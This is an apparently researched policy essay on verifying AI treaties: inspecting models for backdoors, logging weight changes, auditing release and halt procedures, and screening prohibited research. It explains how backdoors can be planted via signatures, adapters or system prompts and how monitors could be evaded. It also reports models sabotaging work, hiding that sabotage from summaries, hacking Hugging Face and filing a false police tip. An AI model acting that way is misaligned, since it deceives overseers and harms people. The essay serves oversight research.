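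Pooling audits helped here too. When a second agent reviewed ten audits that used only questions and data, it detected 49.4 percent of attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single audit. However, the false-alarm rates are based on only five honest runs. Some of those runs received high scores for good reason, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. If one fine-tuning run in a hundred were an attack, and the 56.2 percent detection rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate held, only about 36 percent of alarms would be real.

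### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. Its first result applies to every kind of model, but only when the inspector doesn't have the weights. The backdoor relies on a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To find an input that sets off the backdoor, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

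The second result is stronger but applies only to certain simple classifiers that learn from randomly generated features. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in these classifiers that an inspector can't detect, even with the weights and all the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Both results leave room for inspecting language models. The first does not cover an inspector who can read the weights and might notice the machinery that checks signatures. The second has no proven equivalent for large language models, and it depends on the trainer controlling the random numbers, which the public seed formula in Choi and colleagues' procedure is meant to prevent. Both also concern an inspector who must judge whether a finished model is clean. An inspector who holds the hash of an approved checkpoint only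 has to check whether the model is still the same, and adding a backdoor would change the hash. But the proofs do mean that an inspector should never certify a model as free of backdoors merely because tests found none.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can change what a model does without changing the file the inspector hashed. The simplest way is to change its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Treutlein and colleagues made their sabotaging models by secretly instructing a normal model to sabotage the company's work and then training on its answers. A developer could skip the training and leave the instructions in place. In two attacks that Egler and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned model became dangerous only with a particular system prompt, so an inspector who examined the weights and the instructions separately might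 clear both.

Fine-tuning can also sit in a separate file. LoRA, the economical form of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, produces an *adapter*, two thin matrices B and A whose product the server adds to the original weights as the model runs:

W_running = W + BA

For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of the size Petrowitsch and colleagues used for one backdoor contains about 131,000 numbers, 0.2 percent as many as the matrix. Loading the adapter from a separate file leaves the hash of the main weights file unchanged. To catch an undeclared adapter, the attested program that loads the weights has to either refuse any adapter not on the declared list or hash the weights after adding the adapter.

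Tools and settings also affect what a model can do, as the GPT-6 Astra results showed, so the developer should commit to a fixed list of them. An agent's memory is harder to commit to, because the notes it keeps between tasks may change every minute. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that Microsoft's scanner inspects neither the memory nor the software around the model. The developer could give the inspector a hash of the memory at regular intervals and let the inspector read a random sample of the saved versions.

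### A log of declared changes

Software developers rarely search a finished program for changes, because a version control system records each one as it happens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this comparison to explain why researchers study the differences between models. A treaty could adopt the record itself and require the developer to log every change to an approved model. The log would be a chain of hashes, like Rowstron's transcript:

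Lᵢ = hash(Lᵢ₋₁, old weights, new weights, data, code and settings, stated purpose)

System prompts, adapters and tools would get entries of their own. The inspector then works through the log:

1. It confirms that the running model matches the latest entry, using an attested hash or recomputed answers.
2. It repeats each change, starting from the old weights and using the committed data, and checks that it arrives at the new weights.
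3. It reads the data and compares the two checkpoints, to judge whether the change does what the developer stated.

A small fine-tuning run uses so little compute that compute monitoring can miss it. If the developer declares the run, however, an inspector can easily check it by repeating all of it, which isn't practical for a full training run. Exact replay takes about five times as long as the original run, but replaying the backdoor example at the start of this section would still take only about ten seconds on the original chips.

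Reinforcement learning, which makes up much of a modern model's post-training, is again the main gap, because the developer cannot commit to its data in advance. The log also covers only the copies the developer declares, so the developer could fine-tune another copy in an unmonitored building and the log would still show nothing wrong.

### Finding a change and finding its purpose

An inspector can tell with near certainty whether a model's weights have changed if it has the old hash and can tie the new one to the running system. It can be just as sure about system prompts, adapters and tools if the developer committed to them, but much less sure about memory.

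The inspector's judgement of a change's purpose deserves far less trust. Comparing checkpoints will usually reveal a narrow change that nobody tried to disguise. If the developer dilutes the training or suppresses its traces, detection depends on the inspector's method and how the developer hid the change. If the inspector can only ask questions, finding nothing is very weak evidence that the change was harmless.

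The agreement should therefore treat any undeclared change as a violation, whatever its purpose. A developer that forgot to log a harmless correction could clear itself by handing over the data and settings, so that the inspector could repeat the run and check whether it produces the weights in use, bit for bit. To disguise a harmful change, a developer would have to invent harmless data that produce those same weights. That would be extremely difficult if the replay has to match exactly, but if the inspector allows for rounding errors, the invented data only have to produce weights that are close enough.

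## Checking that safety and security procedures were followed

A log of declared changes records what the developer did to a model, but an agreement may also regulate the procedures around the model, such as who tests it before release, who can stop it and how soon the developer must report an accident. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on such procedures as on the model. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover every place where its models run, which an inspector could not learn from the weights.

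To check whether a procedure was followed, an AI inspector has to work from the records that people and machines leave, because it cannot recompute a decision the way it recomputes a training step. Sometimes it can also try out the procedure itself.

### Turning a release rule into tests on records

Suppose an agreement forbids release before the agreed evaluations are finished and signed off. The parties first have to settle what those words mean. "Release" could be the first public use or the first use by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and the rule could apply at either step between them. "The agreed evaluations" need a list, with a hash for each test and its settings. "Signed off" needs a named officer with a cryptographic key. The inspector can then run four tests:

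1. The hash of the released checkpoint equals the hash in the evaluation records.
2. The last evaluation ended before the approval, and the approval came before the release: t_evaluated < t_approved < t_released.
3. The officer's digital signature is valid and covers both the checkpoint's hash and the results, and the officer held the post on that day.
4. Every evaluation on the list has a result, and the file that the officer signed includes every run that anyone started on that checkpoint, even the failed and abandoned ones.

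Ordinary software can do the first three checks. An honest developer could still fail the first one by compressing the model after testing it, unless it evaluates and declares the compressed copy too. A dishonest developer could pass it by leaving the weights alone and loosening a filter or sending some users to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *configuration drift*. The hash should therefore cover the whole configuration.

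The second test depends on clocks that the developer controls. The order of evaluation and approval is easy to establish, because the officer cannot sign the hash of results that do not exist yet. To help date the other steps, the developer can give the verifier the latest hash of its log every hour. An approval covered by the 14:00 hash must have existed by 14:00. The verifier can observe a public release directly, but it needs a record from the network taps for a release to staff.

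The fourth test is the hardest. It works only if the software that launches evaluations writes an entry in the log when a run starts, before anyone knows the result. Suppose the list has twelve evaluations and the officer signed a file with twelve passes, but the log has fifteen starts. Two of the extra runs stopped when a server crashed. In the third, the model exceeded the limit on hacking ability, and somebody reran the evaluation the next day and got a pass. All twelve passes are genuine, yet the developer broke the rule. An AI inspector can help by reading the error messages and judging whether the crashes were real. It can't detect trial runs on a machine without such a log.

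These tests also say nothing about whether the evaluations were good enough to find a dangerous ability, which depends on elicitation.

### Whether a procedure exists, is in use and works

An inspector could make three separate findings: that a release procedure exists, that the developer followed it, and that it works. The first is by far the easiest because it only requires a document, but the declaration still has to name the right one. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

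The four tests show whether the developer followed the procedure for one release, but not whether the procedure would have stopped a dangerous model. A hundred approvals in a row could mean that every model was safe or that the officer signs everything. The inspector can count the refusals and check how much time passed between the officer opening the report and signing it. A better method is for the inspector to submit checkpoints known to be over a limit, with the knowledge of a few senior people, and count how many the procedure stops. If the procedure stops ten out of ten, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that it would let through no more than about 26 percent of similar models.

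This approach fails for some promises because nobody can say when they apply. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the company might have crossed one of its own red lines. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached the "Critical" level. A model could reach that level by devising and carrying out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. An inspector would have to decide what counts as new and well defended. The halt would last until OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, that condition is met once somebody has written them down, even if nobody has built the safeguards.

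### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

The inspector can check some controls by using them instead of reading the paperwork. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks jobs that run models on the company's research computers. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. OpenAI also built it to stop the output if the system itself goes down.

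An inspector that reads records would take the log of past halt orders and subtract one time from another. That gives the delay for the jobs that somebody chose to stop, measured by the system's own clock. A job that nobody had connected to the system would not appear at all. A live test could go like this:

1. The verifier draws a running job at random, at a moment that the operators do not know in advance.
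2. An authorised member of staff gives the halt order, and the inspector notes the time.
3. A network tap records when the last output leaves the job's servers.
4. The inspector compares that time with the system's own log.
5. On a few other occasions, the staff switch off the control system, and the tap shows whether the output stops then too.

If the verifier orders 59 halts at random times and all of them finish in time, it can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of such halts would too. A developer will accept only a limited number of interruptions, and a government may dislike letting a rival decide when its computers stop. But a halted training run can resume from its last checkpoint, so a few tests a month should be tolerable.

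The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so they exclude the time staff take to notice a problem. At 2,000 tokens a second, the speed in Cankaya's examples, a chip produces 70,000 tokens in 35 seconds, and far more if staff take an hour to notice. The inspector therefore has to test detection separately, for instance by planting suspicious behaviour and timing the alarm. Records are a poor substitute for testing here too. A log showing that Anthropic's monitor was switched on would not have revealed the vulnerabilities that METR's evaluator found by attacking it.

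### Timing an incident report

Reporting rules are easier to check because some of the evidence is outside the company. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Three times matter in such a case: when the model acted (t₀), when someone at the developer first noticed (t₁) and when the developer told the people affected (t₂). The police have their own record of t₀ and t₂, so the developer cannot change either without contradicting that record. Only t₁ depends on internal records. An AI inspector could find it by searching alerts, error reports and staff messages for the earliest mention of the incident, and it is well suited to such tedious work.

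A common rule requires a company to report an incident within a set time of discovering it, say 72 hours. This limits only the time from discovery to report, t₂ − t₁. A company that took eight weeks to notice an incident and reported it the next day would comply, so the rule rewards companies for not looking. The agreement should set a second limit on the time to detection, t₁ − t₀, at least for actions that leave the developer's network. An incident that nobody noticed has no t₁, so the inspector should also read a random sample of what the developer's agents did online and check for incidents the developer missed.

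### What an auditor may conclude

Brundage and colleagues, from the auditing institute AVERI and more than two dozen other organisations, propose four *AI Assurance Levels*. Each level indicates how much an auditor saw and how far others may rely on the verdict.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
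| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's evaluations, and the company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
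| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, attested hardware, short-notice visits, several independent teams | The company kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They estimate, with much uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and level 4 infeasible, though they thought level 4 could become possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

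The release rule appears at level 2, where the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that its samples are representative. A regulator might accept those assumptions, but a rival state can't. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "treaty-grade" for level 4. I think the release rule could be verified at the higher levels sooner than most procedures, because three of its four tests compare hashes, times and signatures, and equipment outside the developer's control can supply some of those. A judgment about a company's safety culture can't be checked against similar records.

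The assurance levels describe what an audit can catch but don't give detection rates, so nobody can yet use a rating of "high assurance" in the formula for how many alarms are real. They do include a useful rule from financial auditing, that the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

Brundage and colleagues also warn about auditing only a company's best-behaved model. A developer may follow the release procedure carefully for its flagship model and skip it for a version fine-tuned for one customer. The inspector should pick releases at random from everything the developer served, not from a list of products.

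### Evaluators inside the companies

Human evaluators have begun to do this work inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators would be free to publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started, with access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

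Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so their readers may end up with less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published a lighter review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing.

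OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
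| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no payment; may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to checkpoints, samples of the run and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Models' internal signals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

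OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI granted or declined, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

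In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

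Losing those messages would seriously hinder someone checking procedures, because they would contain the first mention of an incident or signs that somebody pressed the approving officer to hurry. If "release" includes use by the developer's own staff, Transluce's restriction would also prevent it from publicly reporting a violation involving a model that was never released outside the company. OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole, but a release without the agreed tests is already a violation that the developer cannot fix afterwards.

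*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises the more basic objection that METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. An AI inspector would have no social ties to the company, but whoever trained it could have biased it, and the developer could revoke its access just as easily unless a treaty forbade this. It would avoid most disputes about redaction because only a one-word verdict would be released. The verifier, like METR's readers, would then have a conclusion and little evidence for it, though a later inspector could check the committed records again.

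### Laws and pledges that rest on the companies' own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) depends heavily on procedures that companies write for themselves. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law relies on AI companies to choose their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

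According to Singer and colleagues, one choice California faces in carrying out the law is how detailed those company frameworks must be. Much of what an inspector could check depends on that choice. It is hard to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing before release", but easier if the company promised a list of tests and a named officer. Companies would have a reason to stay vague if the law penalized them for breaking promises but not for making vague ones.

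In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Fortune (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law, with millions of dollars in fines at stake.

The federal government has only voluntary pledges from companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September and agreed on deadlines in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews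 compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

An inspector could confirm all of this from a staff list, a contract, two documents and the minutes of a meeting, but these would show only that the procedures exist. Checking whether the companies follow them will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, which the companies have yet to agree on. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report.

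### When insiders write the records

The main objection to all these tests is that the people being inspected write the records. The engineers who log the test results want the model released, and the company that keeps the meeting minutes wants to pass the inspection.

The usual safeguard is a log that nobody can alter, which Brundage and colleagues require at level 4. Hourly hashes stop anyone from rewriting last month's entries, but they don't stop an engineer from recording that a test passed when it never ran. Attested logging software would help, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers, warns that signed statements from hardware are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre.

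Cross-checks are more powerful, especially for evaluations. A real test run uses particular chips at a particular time and produces thousands of answers that only the tested model would give. The inspector can recompute some of the recorded answers with the committed checkpoint, using a method such as DiFR. If the developer invented the answers or took them from a safer model, they won't match. A developer more or less has to run the evaluation to pass this check, so faking it saves no work. The developer could still have trained the model to do badly on the test, but then the records are accurate and the problem is with the evaluation.

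Human decisions leave weaker evidence than computations do. An inspector can't rerun a decision to confirm that an officer thought about a report before signing it. The inspector can check whether the officer opened the file, whether the meeting in the minutes matches the calendars of the people named, and whether messages from that day discuss the decision. If a different team runs each of these systems, faking consistent records would require people on several teams to collude, which is harder than forging one document.

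Interviews can show how staff make decisions in practice, which logs don't record. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors question staff in several departments and compare their answers with the written policy. That may work in a company, but in a state laboratory a frank answer could end a career or bring worse punishment. Agreement between witnesses there would be weak evidence, and much would depend on protection for whistleblowers.

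An AI inspector could miss breaches of procedure in this material. Comparing a policy with a set of logs resembles comparing a research paper with its code, a task in which Liu and colleagues' best system missed about one discrepancy in five. An inspector that summarises a year of release files could also leave out the one bad release, as Treutlein and colleagues' agent left the evidence of sabotage out of its summaries.

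The inspector's errors also add up across a file. Suppose checking one release takes ten judgements, such as whether a crash was genuine or a summary was fair, and the inspector gets each right 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. A fully compliant release would then pass all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Exact comparisons should replace judgements wherever possible, and people should review the few judgements that remain. As with the locked models, both sides could measure the real error rate before a treaty took effect, in this case by planting faults in half of a set of genuine release files.

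### Security controls

Safety procedures limit what the developer does with a model, while security controls limit what everyone else can do, including thieves, spies and disloyal staff. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging one by the other. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training computers or stored weights exposed. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run them without the safeguards the company tested.

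Some security rules can be checked against records as easily as the release rule. If two people must approve every copy of the weights, each copy in the storage system's log should have two valid signatures that predate it. Nobody who has left the company should be on the list of people who can open the file. An inspector can check a limit on outgoing data at the network cable. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thief would need more than a week to copy it out of a research building whose connection allowed only 10 megabits a second.

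Clean records are weaker evidence about security than about safety, because a competent thief deletes the evidence, whereas a developer that skips an evaluation leaves a gap in its own log. Somebody has to attack the security controls to find out whether they work, for instance by trying to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the model weights and seeing whether anyone notices. Such a test is much better at revealing weak defences than at showing that they would hold against a foreign intelligence service.

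Between rival states, a verdict of "non-compliant" on a security rule reveals to the other side that the weights may be easy to steal, whereas the same verdict on a release rule embarrasses the developer. The inspector should therefore report the full details of security faults to the developer alone, allow a fixed time for repairs, and test again before telling the verifier anything. That delay would be hard to justify for a missed evaluation.

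## Checking that prohibited research is not being done

An agreement may also forbid research, because a developer that finds a better training method can build a stronger model with the same permitted chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Its draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If the trend continued, a developer could obey that limit and, in a little over three years, still match the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. To keep abilities from rising, a verifier would have to lower the limit every year and look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers.

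Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

### Banning the research

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task) or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

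- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the ceilings on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. An international office would classify restricted research as *controlled*, which it would monitor, or *banned*, and could later move the boundary between the two. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

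Article IX, on verification, concentrates on people. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A version on the book website If Anyone Builds It would also track researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

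*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 ways to verify such bans, warns that governments could abuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A ban could also face a First Amendment challenge in American courts. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft, has examined that risk in a separate paper. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

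### Opening the research to everyone

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach in its recommended course, Plan A. The nonprofit published it in July 2026 and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under "total research transparency", the public could see almost everything that a leading company's researchers see, including training code, model designs and results. Weights and customer data would stay secret. If the United States or China disliked a line of research, the two countries would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

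A METR staff member argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this openness would make checking compliance almost trivial, because outsiders could look for themselves. Researchers at rival companies have the expertise and the motive to report a violation. The rules could also be less exact, since the public would see if a company violated their spirit. At present, METR has to justify each question to a company in advance. A friend of the author compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. The author acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

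One critic in the online discussion of Plan A expects open research to eventually produce a method so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI. He would restrict advanced knowledge to vetted researchers and put American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The authors reply that Plan A does try to slow the search for better methods, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They are open to a stricter version if there is political will for it. Another participant points out that under the critic's scheme both governments would learn of the efficient method, and each could then use it secretly. MIRI's auditors have the same weakness.

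Another critic doubts that regulators could keep up. He imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter, but the paper is too vague to reproduce. By the time an American regulator with 200 staff has raised the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. He would rather dismantle the chip industry. The authors accept that this may be as good as Plan A or better, but worry that it would give a hidden project with 100,000 chips a larger advantage.

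Under Plan A, transparency is also supposed to remove the incentive to find better methods, because nobody could keep them secret. That argument looks weak, since researchers like to publish and the first company to use a method still gains time. According to a commenter from a podcast that interviewed a Plan A author, the author agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Plan A therefore needs somebody to classify research quickly and consistently, as the MIRI draft does.

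### An automated review, step by step

Scher proposes that an AI screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only what matters for compliance, for instance that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm. He also suggests that developers register their research plans in advance. Combined with the commitments described earlier, these ideas give a procedure like this:

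1. The developer registers each project, with its purpose, methods and expected use of chips. The treaty defines the categories and gives examples on both sides of each boundary.
2. As the work proceeds, the developer hands over hashes of every code change, experiment setting, run log and research note.
3. The inspector matches every job on the declared chips to a registered project, and reports any job that belongs to none.
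4. It reads each project's files, labels the project permitted, controlled, banned or unclear, and records which files decided the label.
5. It compares the registered purpose with what the developer ran.
6. It refers banned and unclear cases to people, who read the relevant files and hear the developer's explanation.
7. People also review a random sample of the projects that the inspector labelled permitted, to estimate how many violations it misses.

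Suppose a developer registers a project to diagnose skin cancer from photographs. An inspector reads the logs and finds that staff are training language models of five sizes on general web text and changing only the optimiser, the formula that updates the weights. Diagnosing skin cancer does not require this, but researchers test one change at several sizes to find out whether a training method will work on a larger model. The inspector can report the mismatch without guessing at motives.

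Registration makes violations harder to excuse because, as Scher points out, if banned work takes place, either the authorities classified it wrongly or somebody evaded the process. The two main difficulties he sees with the review itself are proving that it covers everything it should and making sure the reviewing AI is competent and uncorrupted. Steps 2 and 3 help with coverage, but only for work on declared chips.

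AI-written code may make the inspector's task easier. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, a share that The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* had already reported. When a researcher asks an AI agent to build an experiment, the request and the agent's work can be saved as text. A treaty inspector might be able to read these transcripts, though this is not an established practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, so sorting them at scale is feasible. It also found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The purpose of an experiment would therefore often appear in a person's instructions. A developer could delete transcripts or use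 an undeclared model, so the records need to be hashed as soon as they are created.

### How well AI can judge research code

No one has published an error rate for sorting secret research into a treaty's categories. The nearest evidence comes from comparing papers with their code, where the best system missed about one discrepancy in five. One reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that papers describe methods briefly, so many different programs can be valid versions of the same description. Agents that start from the code instead report too many trivial details. An inspector would face both problems with a project whose registered purpose was two vague sentences.

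Baumgärtner and Gurevych also ran their test with the code alone, partly because a model may have memorized a published paper during training. An AI inspector would not have memorized secret research, so it might do worse on that than on public code.

However, models are getting better at research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. A model that can plan an experiment can probably also recognise an experiment's purpose, though this test didn't measure that.

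Reading a whole project also gives the inspector more than one chance to detect prohibited research. If it recognises one revealing file in five, the chance that it misses a research programme that leaves 20 such files is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. It would miss a small experiment that leaves three such files about half the time. As with sampled records, this calculation assumes that the inspector's mistakes on different files are independent.

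### Judging one change by purpose and by effect

Even an inspector that understood every file would depend on the treaty's definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) shows this in a harmless setting. It used language models to sort AI papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. The researchers had to supply the definitions, which they call their main design decision. They defined safety more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does and put general gains in reliability in a separate class. With a broader definition, some papers would get a different label.

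An engineer at a company that sells a program for writing up doctors' notes might rewrite the routine for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. The product would give the same results 1.3 times as fast. The new routine would also speed up the training of general-purpose models by the same factor. FlashAttention, published in 2022, is a real example of this kind of improvement.

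The change is legal if judged by its purpose. The request came from the product team, the engineer tested the routine only on the product, and the logs contain no training runs. But a developer that wanted faster training could produce the same evidence by giving the job to its product team.

The inspector measures the routine's effect by timing a standard training program that uses it. A 1.3-fold speedup is worth about three months of progress at the historical rate, and the draft does not specify whether that counts as "significant" or "dramatic". The speedup's importance also depends on what the treaty limits. The draft's ceiling counts operations, and the new routine performs the same calculation in less time, so it wouldn't improve a model trained under that ceiling. If the treaty limited chip-hours instead, the developer could do 30 percent more training. Under either rule, a hidden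 group of 1,000 chips could do as much computation as 1,300 chips without the routine.

The better solution is to allow the routine in the product but keep it out of general-purpose training until the parties approve it. A rule based on purpose is too easy to evade, and a rule based only on effect could ban ordinary product improvements. Scher and colleagues suggest a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs their draft permits. An inspector can compare training code with such a list much more easily than it can judge what an engineer intended.

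The treaty would also need a limit on the total effect of many small changes. Ten gains of 1.3 would multiply to nearly 14, although improvements often overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a combined gain of 7.9 where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. The inspector could train a small reference model twice, with the code from the treaty's first day and with the current code, and calculate

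gain = C_old / C_new

where each C is the computation needed to reach the same level of performance. Small tests can be misleading, however. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with an older design, the gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. The inspector should therefore repeat the comparison at several sizes.

Biologists faced a similar problem of definition. After the Asilomar conference in 1975, they adopted voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and DNA containing toxin genes. Someone could check compliance from an experiment's list of materials, without judging the scientist's purpose or predicting the result. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a broader default in American law by making information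 about producing atomic weapons secret unless a commission released it. An approved list of AI training methods resembles the nuclear rule, because a new method stays off the list until somebody has examined it. A list of banned methods would resemble the Asilomar guidelines but would miss any method its drafters had not foreseen.

### Experiments that fit in a small room

All of this assumes that the inspector can see the research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would have been possible with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 outside monitored facilities. The table converts some of Barnett's figures to that scale:

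| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware used, in H100s | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 9 minutes |
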